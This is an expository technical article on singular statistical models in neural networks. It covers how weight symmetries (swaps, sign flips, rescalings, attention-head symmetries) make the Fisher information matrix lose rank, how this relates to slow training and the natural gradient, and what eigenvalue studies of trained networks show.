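# Singular models and the geometry of neural network parameter space: weight symmetries, the degenerate Fisher metric and slow training

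## Statistical models, Fisher information and what makes a model singular

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit some data. The set of all weight settings is the network's parameter space. Different points in this space can give exactly the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Some of these equivalent points are isolated from each other, while others form whole lines or surfaces along which the weights change but the function does not. On such a line, the Fisher information matrix, the standard measure of distance between nearby models, assigns length zero to some changes of the weights. Statisticians call a model with this property singular.

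Much of classical statistics assumes that models are not singular. Singularity also matters for training, because gradient descent, the usual training method, can slow down badly near parameter values where the Fisher information matrix is not invertible.

### A network as a statistical model

Write $f(x,\theta)$ for the output of a network with input $x$ and weights $\theta$. There is no probability in this function yet. Adding noise to the output supplies it:

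$$y = f(x,\theta) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For a given input and given weights, the output now has the density

$$p(y\mid x,\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,(y-f(x,\theta))^2\right).$$

Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, use this construction for networks with one hidden layer, and Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, use it for networks with several outputs. Taking the negative logarithm gives

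$$-\log p(y\mid x,\theta) = \tfrac12\,(y-f(x,\theta))^2 + \tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

The last term does not involve the weights, so minimising squared error over a data set is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data under Gaussian noise. A noise variance other than 1 only rescales the error.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that other losses $L(y,z)$, for target $y$ and prediction $z$, also correspond to probability densities whenever $\exp(-L)$ has the same finite integral over $y$ for every $z$. The input distribution $q(x)$ does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of every derivative with respect to them.

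### The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher matrix

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability densities $p$ and $r$:

$$D(p\,\|\,r) = \int p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{r(y)}\,dy .$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the strict sense, since exchanging $p$ and $r$ generally changes its value. For two weight settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the Gaussian network the integral is easy. With $y = f(x,\theta)+\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the ratio comes to $\tfrac12(f-f')^2 + \varepsilon\,(f-f')$, where $f'$ is short for $f(x,\theta')$. The noise term averages to zero, which leaves

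$$D(\theta\,\|\,\theta') = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[(f(x,\theta)-f(x,\theta'))^2\right],$$

half the mean squared difference between the two outputs. The divergence vanishes exactly when the two settings compute the same function on the inputs that occur.

Now let the second setting be a small step away, $\theta' = \theta + d\theta$. To first order the output changes by $\nabla_\theta f\cdot d\theta$, so

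$$D(\theta\,\|\,\theta+d\theta) \approx \tfrac12\, d\theta^{T} G(\theta)\, d\theta, \qquad G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^{T}\right].$$

$G$ is the network's Fisher information matrix, the average over inputs of the outer product of the output's gradient with itself. The general definition instead averages the outer product of the score, which is the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the parameters. *Dynamics of Learning in MLP* (Amari, Ozeki and colleagues, 2018) derives the score for a single neuron with Gaussian noise, which is $\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta f$. The two formulas agree because $\varepsilon^2$ averages to 1.

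The relation between $G$ and the divergence holds well beyond the Gaussian case. In an expansion of the divergence in powers of $d\theta$, the constant and linear terms vanish because the divergence has its minimum value of zero at $d\theta = 0$. Martens shows that the remainder is $\tfrac12 d\theta^T G\,d\theta$ plus terms of third order. The divergence is therefore symmetric to second order, and $\sqrt{d\theta^T G\,d\theta}$ can serve as the length of a small step. Adding up these lengths along a path gives the length of the path. Geometers call such a rule for measuring length, which may vary from point to point, a metric. Unlike ordinary length in weight space, this length depends only on how the predictions move. Expressing a weight in different units changes $d\theta$ and $G$ together and leaves the length unchanged.

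For any direction $v$ in weight space, $v^T G v = \mathbb{E}_x[(v\cdot\nabla_\theta f)^2]$, which is never negative. It is zero only if moving along $v$ leaves the output unchanged, to first order, at essentially every input. So $G$ loses rank exactly where the partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights are linearly dependent as functions of $x$. Checking for this dependence is usually the quickest way to tell whether $G$ is singular.

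The average above runs over outputs that the model generates, whereas Murfet and colleagues average over the true distribution of the data. The two matrices have different entries away from a perfect fit. For Gaussian regression, they still have the same null directions as long as the data are noisy, because switching distributions only gives each input a different positive weight. At a perfect fit the two matrices are equal, and $G$ also equals the Hessian of the expected loss (its matrix of second derivatives), as Sumio Watanabe (2012) notes in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*.

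### Regular and singular models

Watanabe calls a model regular if the map from parameters to probability distributions is one-to-one and $G$ is positive definite everywhere, meaning that $v^T G v > 0$ for every nonzero $v$. A model that fails either condition is singular. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, explained in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that together the conditions mean, in plain terms, that changing the parameter changes the model.

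Neither condition implies the other. In the one-parameter model $y = w^3 + \varepsilon$, every $w$ gives a different distribution, yet the derivative $3w^2$ is zero at $w=0$, so $G = 9w^4$ is zero there too. Conversely, a network unit $a\tanh(bx)$ computes the same function at $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$, although $G$ can be positive definite at both points. Isolated copies like these cause little trouble, because one can restrict attention to a neighbourhood of one of them. The case that matters for neural networks is a continuous curve of copies. Moving along the curve leaves $f$ unchanged, so the direction of the curve has zero length in the Fisher metric and the model fails both conditions.

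Papers define "singular" differently. *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) calls a point "singular" if $G$ is degenerate there and "unidentifiable" if some other parameter gives the same distribution. *Squared families* (2025) uses only the rank of $G$, so a sign flip would not make a model singular. *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (Yamada and Watanabe, 2011) applies the terms to a model together with the true distribution, so the same network can be regular for one true distribution and singular for another.

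A zero eigenvalue of $G$ does not always rule out consistent estimation along the corresponding direction. In the cubic model, $G$ is zero at $w=0$, but enough data will still determine $w^3$ and hence $w$, only more slowly than usual. *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) describes a model with degenerate $G$ as locally flat in some direction and concludes that consistent estimation along that direction is impossible. This is right for a curve of identical functions but too strong for the cubic model. Degeneracy of $G$ concerns only first-order change, and higher-order changes need separate analysis.

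Singular models are common. Models with hierarchical layers or hidden variables are generally singular. Watanabe's list includes neural networks, mixtures of Gaussians, reduced rank regression, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) adds non-negative matrix factorisation and latent Dirichlet allocation, a model of topics in text.

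The extent of the degeneracy in parameter space depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit. With ReLU units, which output $\max(0,u)$, Murfet and colleagues show that $G$ is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting because of a scaling symmetry. Degeneracy is less widespread with smooth units such as tanh. Fukumizu proved in 1996 that irreducibility, roughly the absence of redundant hidden units, is enough to make $G$ positive definite (cited in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, 2025). In tanh networks, the degenerate points form a thin subset of the space.

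### One tanh unit

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and two weights:

$$y = a\tanh(bx) + \varepsilon .$$

Amari and colleagues open their survey with the same model, with a vector in place of $b$. The gradient of the output with respect to $(a,b)$ is

$$\nabla f = \left(\tanh(bx),\; a\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx)\right),$$

where $\mathrm{sech}^2(u) = 1-\tanh^2(u)$ is the derivative of $\tanh(u)$. Averaging the outer product over inputs gives

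$$G = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(bx)] & a\,\mathbb{E}[x\tanh(bx)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx)] \\ a\,\mathbb{E}[x\tanh(bx)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx)] & a^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2\,\mathrm{sech}^4(bx)] \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $a=0$, the second entry of the gradient vanishes. If $b=0$, the first entry vanishes, because $\tanh(0)=0$, and the second reduces to $ax$.

| Weights | Gradient of the output | Rank of $G$ | Steps of zero length |
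|---|---|---|---|
| $a\neq0,\ b\neq0$ | both entries present | 2 | none |
| $a=0,\ b\neq0$ | $(\tanh(bx),\,0)$ | 1 | changes of $b$ |
| $b=0,\ a\neq0$ | $(0,\,ax)$ | 1 | changes of $a$ |
| $a=b=0$ | $(0,\,0)$ | 0 | all |

Every point on the cross formed by the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$ gives the zero function. If the outgoing weight $a$ is zero, the unit contributes nothing to the output, whatever the value of $b$. If $b$ is zero, the unit's activation is zero for every input, so $a$ has no effect.

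To justify the first row of the table, suppose a nonzero step $(v_1,v_2)$ had zero length at a point off the cross. Then $v_1\tanh(bx) + v_2\,a\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx) = 0$ at every input, and multiplying by $\cosh^2(bx)$ gives $\tfrac12 v_1\sinh(2bx) + v_2\,a\,x = 0$. Since $\sinh(2bx)$ is not proportional to $x$, this cannot hold if the inputs take two different nonzero magnitudes.

$G$ can have full rank and still be nearly singular. Near the crossing, $\tanh(bx)$ is close to $bx$, so the output is close to $abx$ and depends almost entirely on the product $ab$. Raising $a$ while lowering $b$ to keep the product constant barely changes the function. With standard normal inputs and $a=b=0.1$, the larger eigenvalue of $G$ is about 0.02 and the smaller one is about $10^{-6}$.

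At the crossing itself, $G$ is the zero matrix, but a diagonal step still changes the function. The divergence between the zero function and the unit at $(a,b)$ is $\tfrac12 a^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(bx)]$, or about $\tfrac12 a^2b^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ for small weights. This is fourth order in the step size, so a quadratic form does not capture it.

Yamada and Watanabe show that two models with the same set of perfect fits can have divergences that differ at these higher orders. Adding a term to the unit gives $y = s x^2 + a\tanh(bx) + \varepsilon$. If the true function is zero, the parameters that fit it again form two crossing lines, $s=0$ with $ab=0$, and the divergence lies between two constant multiples of $s^2 + (ab)^2$. If $sx$ replaces $sx^2$, the same two lines fit the truth, but the divergence behaves like $(s+ab)^2 + a^2b^6$. Along $s=-ab$, the linear term cancels the leading part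 of the tanh, leaving a divergence of order $a^2b^6$, which is far flatter than in the first model.

Treating all weight settings that compute the same function as one point gives the network's function space. For the single tanh unit, the cross collapses to a point. The sign flip merges opposite quadrants of the $(a,b)$ plane, leaving two pieces joined only at that point, as Amari and colleagues describe it.

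### Gradient flow, natural gradient and plateaus

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, written as the differential equation $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$ for a loss $L$. For squared error, $\nabla L = -\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\nabla_\theta f]$. The output gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ appears in both the training equation and the Fisher matrix, which links the geometry to the speed of learning. If a direction $v$ has zero Fisher length, then $v\cdot\nabla_\theta f = 0$ at every input, so the loss has no slope along $v$ whatever the targets are. In the one-unit network, the parameters never move if training starts exactly at the crossing. If it starts elsewhere on the line $a=0$, only $a$ can move at first.

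A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls, followed by a faster drop.

The natural gradient replaces $\nabla L$ with $G^{-1}\nabla L$. Martens derives it as the direction of steepest descent when step size is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of distance in weight space. Small eigenvalues of $G$ become large eigenvalues of $G^{-1}$, so the method takes long steps in directions that barely affect the predictions. On the cross, $G$ has no inverse, so the natural gradient is undefined.

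### A short history

Hotelling in 1930 and Rao in 1945 independently proposed using the Fisher matrix to measure lengths in a space of statistical models, according to *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (2019). Amari and colleagues credit Hotelling and Weyl, both writing in 1939, with noticing the strange behaviour of likelihood ratios in mixtures of Gaussians. A mixture of two Gaussians with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and proportions $v$ and $1-v$ has a similar cross. If the centres coincide, the proportions do not matter, and if one Gaussian's proportion is zero, that Gaussian's centre does not matter. Amari and colleagues complain that statisticians set such cases aside as pathological for decades afterwards.

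The mathematician Shun-ichi Amari proposed stochastic gradient training for networks with hidden units in 1967 and later developed information geometry, which studies statistical models as curved spaces under the Fisher metric. *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (Amari, 1996) combined the two and argued for the natural gradient because it gives the true direction of steepest descent in such a space. *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) suggested that this method might eliminate plateaus in training, or at least make them less serious. On the statistical side, Hagiwara, Toda and Usui had already found in 1993 that AIC, a standard criterion for choosing a model's size, worked poorly for neural networks, and Hagiwara's group traced the failure to the networks' singular structure.

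Watanabe approached the subject through Bayesian statistics. Around 2000 he began to apply resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry that Hironaka proved in 1964, to the set of parameters that match the true distribution. This work produced singular learning theory, whose central quantity, the learning coefficient, replaces half the parameter count.

Amari's school mainly studied how a network moves near a singularity during training, while Watanabe's studied how the singularity affects inference once the data have been observed. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes the two schools as having worked on the same spaces for two decades in mostly separate vocabularies. It also says that information geometry assumes a non-degenerate metric and so has nothing to offer on the singular set. This is a little unfair to Amari, whose group published on degenerate metrics and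 their effect on training from 2000 to 2018.

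## Which weight symmetries make the Fisher matrix lose rank

In the one-unit tanh network, the lines of weights that give the same function make $G$ degenerate, but the sign flip does not. Larger networks have many more symmetries, and the effect of each on $G$ depends on whether it changes the weights continuously or in a jump.

### Swaps and sign flips

A weight symmetry is an invertible map $T$ on parameter space such that $f(x,T\theta)=f(x,\theta)$ for every input $x$ and weight setting $\theta$. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish these maps from those that preserve the loss but change the function. For instance, if a training loss depends only on inner products between pairs of outputs, rotating all the outputs changes the function but not the loss. The Fisher matrix of Gaussian regression depends on the function, so only maps that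 preserve the function matter here.

Take a network with $h$ tanh units,

$$f(x,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} v_i\tanh(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of unit $i$'s $n$ incoming weights and $v_i$ is its outgoing weight. Exchanging $(w_1,v_1)$ with $(w_2,v_2)$ only reorders the sum. Replacing $(w_i,v_i)$ by $(-w_i,-v_i)$ has no effect either, because tanh is an odd function. Together, the swaps and flips give a typical function $2^h h!$ equivalent weight settings, which is 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

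Since these maps only reorder weights and change their signs, $T$ is an orthogonal matrix. Differentiating $f(x,T\theta)=f(x,\theta)$ gives $\nabla f(x,T\theta)=T\,\nabla f(x,\theta)$, and therefore

$$G(T\theta)=T\,G(\theta)\,T^{T}.$$

The two matrices have the same eigenvalues. If $G$ has full rank at one weight setting, it has full rank at all the copies.

### Where a swap leaves the weights unchanged

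The exceptions are the points that $T$ maps to themselves. Let $T\theta^*=\theta^*$, and let $u$ be a direction that $T$ reverses, so $Tu=-u$. Then for any small number $e$,

$$f(x,\theta^*+eu)=f(x,T(\theta^*+eu))=f(x,\theta^*-eu).$$

The output is an even function of $e$, so its derivative at $e=0$ is zero for every input, and $u$ is therefore a null direction of $G$. The argument requires only that the network be differentiable, so it also applies to swapping two channels of a convolutional layer or two attention heads of a transformer.

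Swapping two tanh units leaves the weights unchanged when $w_1=w_2$ and $v_1=v_2$. From such a point, the swap reverses any step that changes the two units' weights by opposite amounts. There are $n+1$ independent steps like this, so at least half of the $2n+2$ independent directions in a two-unit network are null.

Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves a version of this result for reflections in general. If a reflection of parameter space preserves the loss on every training example, then at any point on the mirror (the set of points the reflection leaves fixed), the gradient for each example has no component perpendicular to the mirror. Rescaling, rotation and permutation symmetries all contain such reflections. Ziyin concludes that the Fisher matrix is singular on every mirror. This conclusion also requires the reflection to preserve the model's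 distribution, a condition that Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) state explicitly in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*.

Fixed points do not account for all the lost rank. Suppose two units have the same incoming weights $w$ but different outgoing weights. The swap now moves the point, yet the two units together contribute

$$v_1\tanh(w\cdot x)+v_2\tanh(w\cdot x)=(v_1+v_2)\tanh(w\cdot x).$$

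When $w_1=w_2$, only the sum of the outgoing weights matters. Raising $v_1$ and lowering $v_2$ by the same amount leaves the function unchanged, so every point on the line $v_1+v_2=s$ is equivalent to the point $v_1=v_2=s/2$, which the swap fixes. The set $w_1=w_2$ is called the overlap singularity. Amari and colleagues note a corresponding singularity at $w_1=-w_2$, where only the difference $v_1-v_2$ matters.

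The Fisher matrix also loses rank in the incoming weights along this line. The derivatives of the output with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $v_1\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(w\cdot x)$ and $v_2\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(w\cdot x)$. These are proportional, so any pair of steps with $v_1\,dw_1+v_2\,dw_2=0$ leaves the output unchanged to first order. This gives $n$ null directions in addition to the one for the outgoing weights, for a total of $n+1$, the same as at the fixed point.

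These $n$ directions do change the function at second order. Move the first unit's incoming weights by $v_2\,\delta$ and the second's by $-v_1\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small vector. With $\varphi=\tanh$, the output changes by

$$\tfrac12\,v_1v_2(v_1+v_2)\,(\delta\cdot x)^2\,\varphi''(w\cdot x)$$

plus terms of third order. So the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows only as the fourth power of the step. At a typical overlap point with $n$ inputs, one null direction runs along a line of identical functions and the other $n$ separate the two units very gradually. The same second-order term affects how the loss curves at critical points that a network inherits from a smaller one.

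Elimination singularities, where a unit's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, follow the same pattern. The unit's sign flip fixes only the points where both sets of weights are zero, but $G$ loses rank wherever either the incoming or the outgoing weights are zero.

### Counting ranks for two tanh units

The rank of $G$ is the number of linearly independent functions of $x$ among the partial derivatives of the output. *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning* (Sun and Nielsen, 2021) calls it the local dimensionality of the model, because it is the number of independent directions in which the predictions can change to first order.

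For two tanh units, the $2n+2$ derivatives are $\tanh(w_1\cdot x)$, $\tanh(w_2\cdot x)$, and the components of $v_1\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(w_1\cdot x)$ and $v_2\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(w_2\cdot x)$. At typical weights they are linearly independent. On the overlap singularity, the two tanh functions coincide and the two vectors are proportional, so only one tanh and the $n$ components of one vector remain independent. The Fisher matrix then has rank $n+1$, unless both outgoing weights are zero.

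If $v_1=0$ and the other weights are typical, the derivatives with respect to $w_1$ vanish. Both tanh functions remain, along with the $n$ derivatives for the second unit's incoming weights, so the rank is $n+2$. If $w_1=0$ and $v_1\neq0$, only the derivative with respect to $v_1$ vanishes, and the rank is $2n+1$. With ten inputs there are 22 weights, and the three ranks are 11, 12 and 21.

All three cases can represent the same function. A network with two hidden units can compute $s\tanh(w\cdot x)$ by using identical units whose outgoing weights sum to $s$, by setting one unit's outgoing weight to zero, or by setting one unit's incoming weights to zero. So even the number of null directions can vary among weight settings that compute the same function.

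The singular sets also differ in dimension. The single equation $v_1=0$ defines a set of dimension 21 in the 22-dimensional parameter space, and training crosses it whenever $v_1$ changes sign. The overlap requires ten equations, so it has dimension 12. A path through parameter space would generally miss it unless something steered the path there.

A bias acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the first two rank formulas still hold with $n+1$ in place of $n$. Biases also add another redundancy, which Amari and colleagues mention and then set aside. If two units have zero incoming weights apart from their biases, both output constants, and only the sum of their contributions affects the network's output.

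### Continuous symmetries

Now suppose a symmetry comes as a smooth family $T_\alpha$, with $T_0$ the identity. Write $\xi(\theta)$ for the velocity of $T_\alpha\theta$ at $\alpha=0$. Differentiating $f(x,T_\alpha\theta)=f(x,\theta)$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives

$$\xi(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta)=0$$

at every input. Wherever $\xi(\theta)$ is not zero, it is a null direction of $G$. No weights have to coincide or vanish.

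Take the linear unit $y=abx+\varepsilon$, with inputs scaled so that $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$. The gradient of the output is $(bx,\,ax)$, so

$$G=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det G=a^2b^2-(ab)^2=0$$

at every point. The symmetry multiplies $a$ by a nonzero number $g$ and divides $b$ by it. Its velocity at $g=1$ is $(a,-b)$, and $G$ sends this vector to zero. The perpendicular direction $(b,a)$ has eigenvalue $a^2+b^2$, and moving along it changes the product $ab$. Ersoy and colleagues build their minimal model of learning from two such pairs.

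The rank of this $G$ is 1 everywhere except at $a=b=0$, where it is 0. Away from the origin the degeneracy is harmless, since replacing $a$ and $b$ with the single parameter $p=ab$ gives a regular model. This replacement fails at the origin, where both partial derivatives of $p$ vanish. In a network with continuous symmetries the determinant is zero everywhere, so one has to find the special points by looking for further drops in rank.

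Zhao and colleagues catalogue symmetries by network component. The table below lists the number of null directions for each continuous symmetry, found by counting its independent velocities when the weight matrices have full rank. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input to have a standard spread. Softmax turns output scores into probabilities. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that adds a product of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix.

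| Component | Change of weights that preserves the function | Null directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Multiply incoming weights by $g>0$, divide outgoing weights by $g$ | 1 per unit |
| Two linear layers with $h$ units between them | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse | $h^2$ |
| Queries and keys of one attention head | The same, in the $d_k$-dimensional space where they meet | $d_k^2$ |
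| Values and output matrix of one attention head | The same, in the $d_v$-dimensional value space | $d_v^2$ |
| LoRA update of rank $r$ | The same, between the two thin matrices | $r^2$ |
| Linear layer before batch normalisation | Multiply the incoming weights of a unit by $g>0$ | 1 per unit |
| Softmax output | Add one vector to the incoming weights of every output | Number of units feeding the output |

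An attention head compares a query with a key by taking their inner product, which depends on the query and key matrices only through the product $W^Q(W^K)^T$. Multiplying $W^Q$ on the right by an invertible matrix and $W^K$ by its inverse transpose therefore changes nothing. For a head with 64 key dimensions and 64 value dimensions in a transformer of width 512, the two attention rows of the table give 8,192 null directions among 131,072 weights, or one for every sixteen weights. The count is smaller in models that rotate queries and keys by an angle depending on position, because the invertible matrix must then commute with the rotations.

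In ReLU networks, continuous symmetries already reduce the rank of the Fisher matrix, and the overlap singularity reduces it further. For a ReLU unit, the derivative with respect to the outgoing weight is a linear combination of the derivatives with respect to the $n$ incoming weights, so each unit contributes at most $n$ independent functions. Two typical ReLU units have rank $2n$, which falls to $n$ if their incoming weights are the same. In a linear network, the rank is $n$ in both cases.

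| Weights of two units | Tanh | ReLU | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | $2n+2$ | $2n$ | $n$ |
| $w_1=w_2$, outgoing weights not zero | $n+1$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| $v_1=0$, other weights typical | $n+2$ | $n+1$ | $n$ |
| The same three ranks for $n=10$ | 22, 11, 12 | 20, 10, 11 | 10, 10, 10 |

Mixing two units accounts for $2^2=4$ of the linear network's 12 null directions at $n=10$. The other eight are changes to the incoming weights that cancel in the output. They exist whenever the hidden layer is wider than the output but narrower than the input. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) gives a general formula for this case, which also yields 12.

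### Theorems that rule out other redundancies

A tanh network with one hidden layer is irreducible if no hidden unit's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero and no two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a common sign. Sussmann proved in 1992 that two irreducible networks computing the same function have the same number of hidden units and differ only by swaps and sign flips, so these form a complete list of symmetries for irreducible networks. He also proved that a network is reducible exactly when some network with fewer hidden units computes the same function, as Farrugia-Roberts recounts in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023). According to Zhao and colleagues, Kůrková and Kainen proved a similar completeness result in 1994 for activation functions that level off to constants.

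These theorems concern equal functions, while the rank of $G$ concerns derivatives. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, supplied the missing link for one hidden layer of sigmoid units $s(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ with biases. If the input density is continuous and positive everywhere, $G$ is singular if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- some hidden unit has zero incoming weights, apart from its bias;
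- some hidden unit has zero outgoing weights;
- two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

Each condition clearly makes $G$ singular. For the converse, suppose none of the conditions holds and some linear combination of the derivatives is zero at every input. Fukumizu restricts the inputs to a line on which the units remain distinct, so each unit becomes a function $s(mt+c)$ of $t$. This function extends to complex $t$, where it blows up at an evenly spaced row of points. The rows differ from unit to unit, so the blow-ups cannot all cancel, and every coefficient must be zero.

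Deleting or merging redundant units therefore makes $G$ invertible again without changing the function. Fukumizu used this in a training procedure that removes a unit whenever doing so would change the output by less than a threshold proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples.

In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel proved that for tanh networks of any depth with generic weights, swaps and sign flips are again the only symmetries that preserve the output. Generic here means that all biases in a layer are nonzero and differ in absolute value, all weights are nonzero, and certain ratios of weights do not equal fractions with small denominators. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, note that the earlier uniqueness results all rest on genericity conditions.

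Generic uniqueness implies that $G$ has full rank at typical weights of a deep tanh network. If $G$ had lower rank throughout some open region, equivalent weights would form curves there, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not describe the exceptional weights, which include the singular regions, so for deep networks it gives no exact list comparable to Fukumizu's.

### ReLU networks and transformers

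ReLU networks have equivalences beyond swaps and rescaling, which Zhao and colleagues call hidden symmetries. The simplest comes from a unit $\max(0,ax+b)$ that never switches on. It outputs zero at both $(a,b)=(0,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, but no rescaling connects them. If inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the unit stays off under every small change of its weights from $(0,-1)$, so all its derivatives are zero throughout an open region. In a tanh network, extra null directions of the Fisher matrix occur only on a thin set.

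Units can also be equivalent in less obvious ways. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that two-layer ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond swaps and rescaling unless two units switch on along the same boundary. That can be true only of typical weights, since

$$\max(0,x)+\max(0,1-x)=1+\max(0,-x)+\max(0,x-1)$$

for every $x$. The boundaries are 0 and 1 on both sides of the equation, but the incoming weights have opposite signs, and multiplying by a positive number cannot reverse a sign. This equivalence is a jump and costs no additional rank. With an output bias included, $G$ has rank 5 out of 7 at both settings, which is what two typical ReLU units have.

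If every layer is wider than the input, or if layer widths never increase with depth, a set of positive volume in parameter space has no hidden symmetries. The survey describes experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which the chance of having no hidden symmetry rose with input dimension and width and fell with depth. Grigsby's group had also shown that the rank can vary among ReLU weight settings that compute the same function, as it does for two tanh units.

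The list of symmetries is less certain for transformers. Each head has the query-key and value-output symmetries from the table, and swapping whole heads is also a discrete symmetry. The fixed-point argument applies to that swap. If two heads have identical query, key and value matrices, only the sum of their output matrices matters, just as for two tanh units.

The completeness result that Zhao and colleagues report for attention applies to a simplified version without softmax. Henry and colleagues proved in 2025 that a deep stack of such layers has only three types of symmetry: inserting an invertible matrix between queries and keys, inserting one between the values of a layer and the queries and keys of the next, and moving a constant factor between the query-key product and the values. They conjecture, with numerical support, that restoring softmax removes only the third type. A complete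 transformer also has normalisation and feed-forward layers, so these results are not yet a Fukumizu-style theorem for the models in use.

### What trained networks show

Trained networks have far more small Fisher eigenvalues than exact symmetries can explain. Some eigenvalues are zero only because $G$ was estimated on too few inputs. With $m$ outputs and $N$ examples, the estimated matrix is a sum of $mN$ outer products, so its rank is at most $mN$. A network with a million weights and one output has at least 950,000 null directions when the estimate uses 50,000 examples. Sun and Nielsen call null directions caused by limited data observed singularities, as opposed to the intrinsic ones that remain with unlimited data.

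The Fisher matrix would have many small eigenvalues even with unlimited data. Sun and Nielsen quote calculations by Karakida and colleagues for wide networks with random weights, in which the mean eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, where $M$ is the width, while the mean of the squared eigenvalues approaches a constant. The largest eigenvalue is at least the mean of the squares divided by the mean, so it must grow with $M$. The share of eigenvalues above any fixed threshold falls at least as fast as $1/M$. A wide random network therefore has a few very large eigenvalues and many close to zero, even if no two units coincide.

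In *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, Mao (2025) found a similar imbalance after training. The Fisher eigenvalues of trained networks drop sharply at first, then many small ones spread evenly over an exponentially large range, a pattern physicists call "sloppy". Mao attributes this pattern to the data, because the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix follow it too in common vision, language and audio tasks. If some combination of pixels hardly varies from image to image, the weights that respond to it have little effect on the predictions.

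Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the near-zero eigenvalues to the architecture instead. Their starting point is that a linear network has a huge number of exact null directions, and that a ReLU network is partly linear. They connect the two with the activation

$$g(z)=\left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right)z+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,|z|,$$

which is linear at $\epsilon=0$ and ReLU at $\epsilon=1$. The output gradient splits in the same way, into a linear part and an absolute-value part. Along a symmetry direction of the linear network the linear part contributes nothing, so only the factor $\epsilon/2$ remains. Squaring the gradient to form $G$ then gives eigenvalues of order $\epsilon^2$.

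They tested this on a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, at weights that fit the data exactly. In the linear network, 400 of the 460 weight directions are null. Twenty of these, the rescalings, stayed null at every $\epsilon$. Almost all the others followed the $\epsilon^2$ law up to the full ReLU, and their eigenvectors stayed almost entirely within the linear network's 400-dimensional null space.

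The abstract calls the symmetries weakly broken, which is only partly right at $\epsilon=1$. At that value, the linear and absolute-value parts enter $G$ with equal weight, and their traces are equal because $|z|^2=z^2$. Each added eigenvalue is small because the absolute-value part spreads much of its curvature over hundreds of directions, while the linear part has only 60. The gap between large and small eigenvalues is correspondingly modest.

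The more realistic test used a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 image set to 53% test accuracy. Its exact continuous symmetries give 384 null directions, under 0.1% of the total. Rescaling accounts for 256 of them, one for each hidden unit, and the softmax output for the other 128. Removing the ReLUs but keeping the trained weights gives a linear network for comparison. That network has 383,232 exact null directions, leaving 27,648 that can affect the predictions.

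Before training, Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the 100 strongest directions of variation in the images to equal variance and left the rest much weaker. With nine effective outputs, the comparison network then has $100\times9=900$ directions of high curvature, and its remaining directions form a nearly flat subspace. The 900 leading Hessian eigenvectors of the ReLU network had almost no overlap with this subspace, except for nine outliers caused by the positive average activation of ReLU units. A random vector would have an overlap of about 0.998, because the subspace contains 99.8% of all directions. The first 5,000 eigenvectors covered about 95% of the 900 predicted directions.

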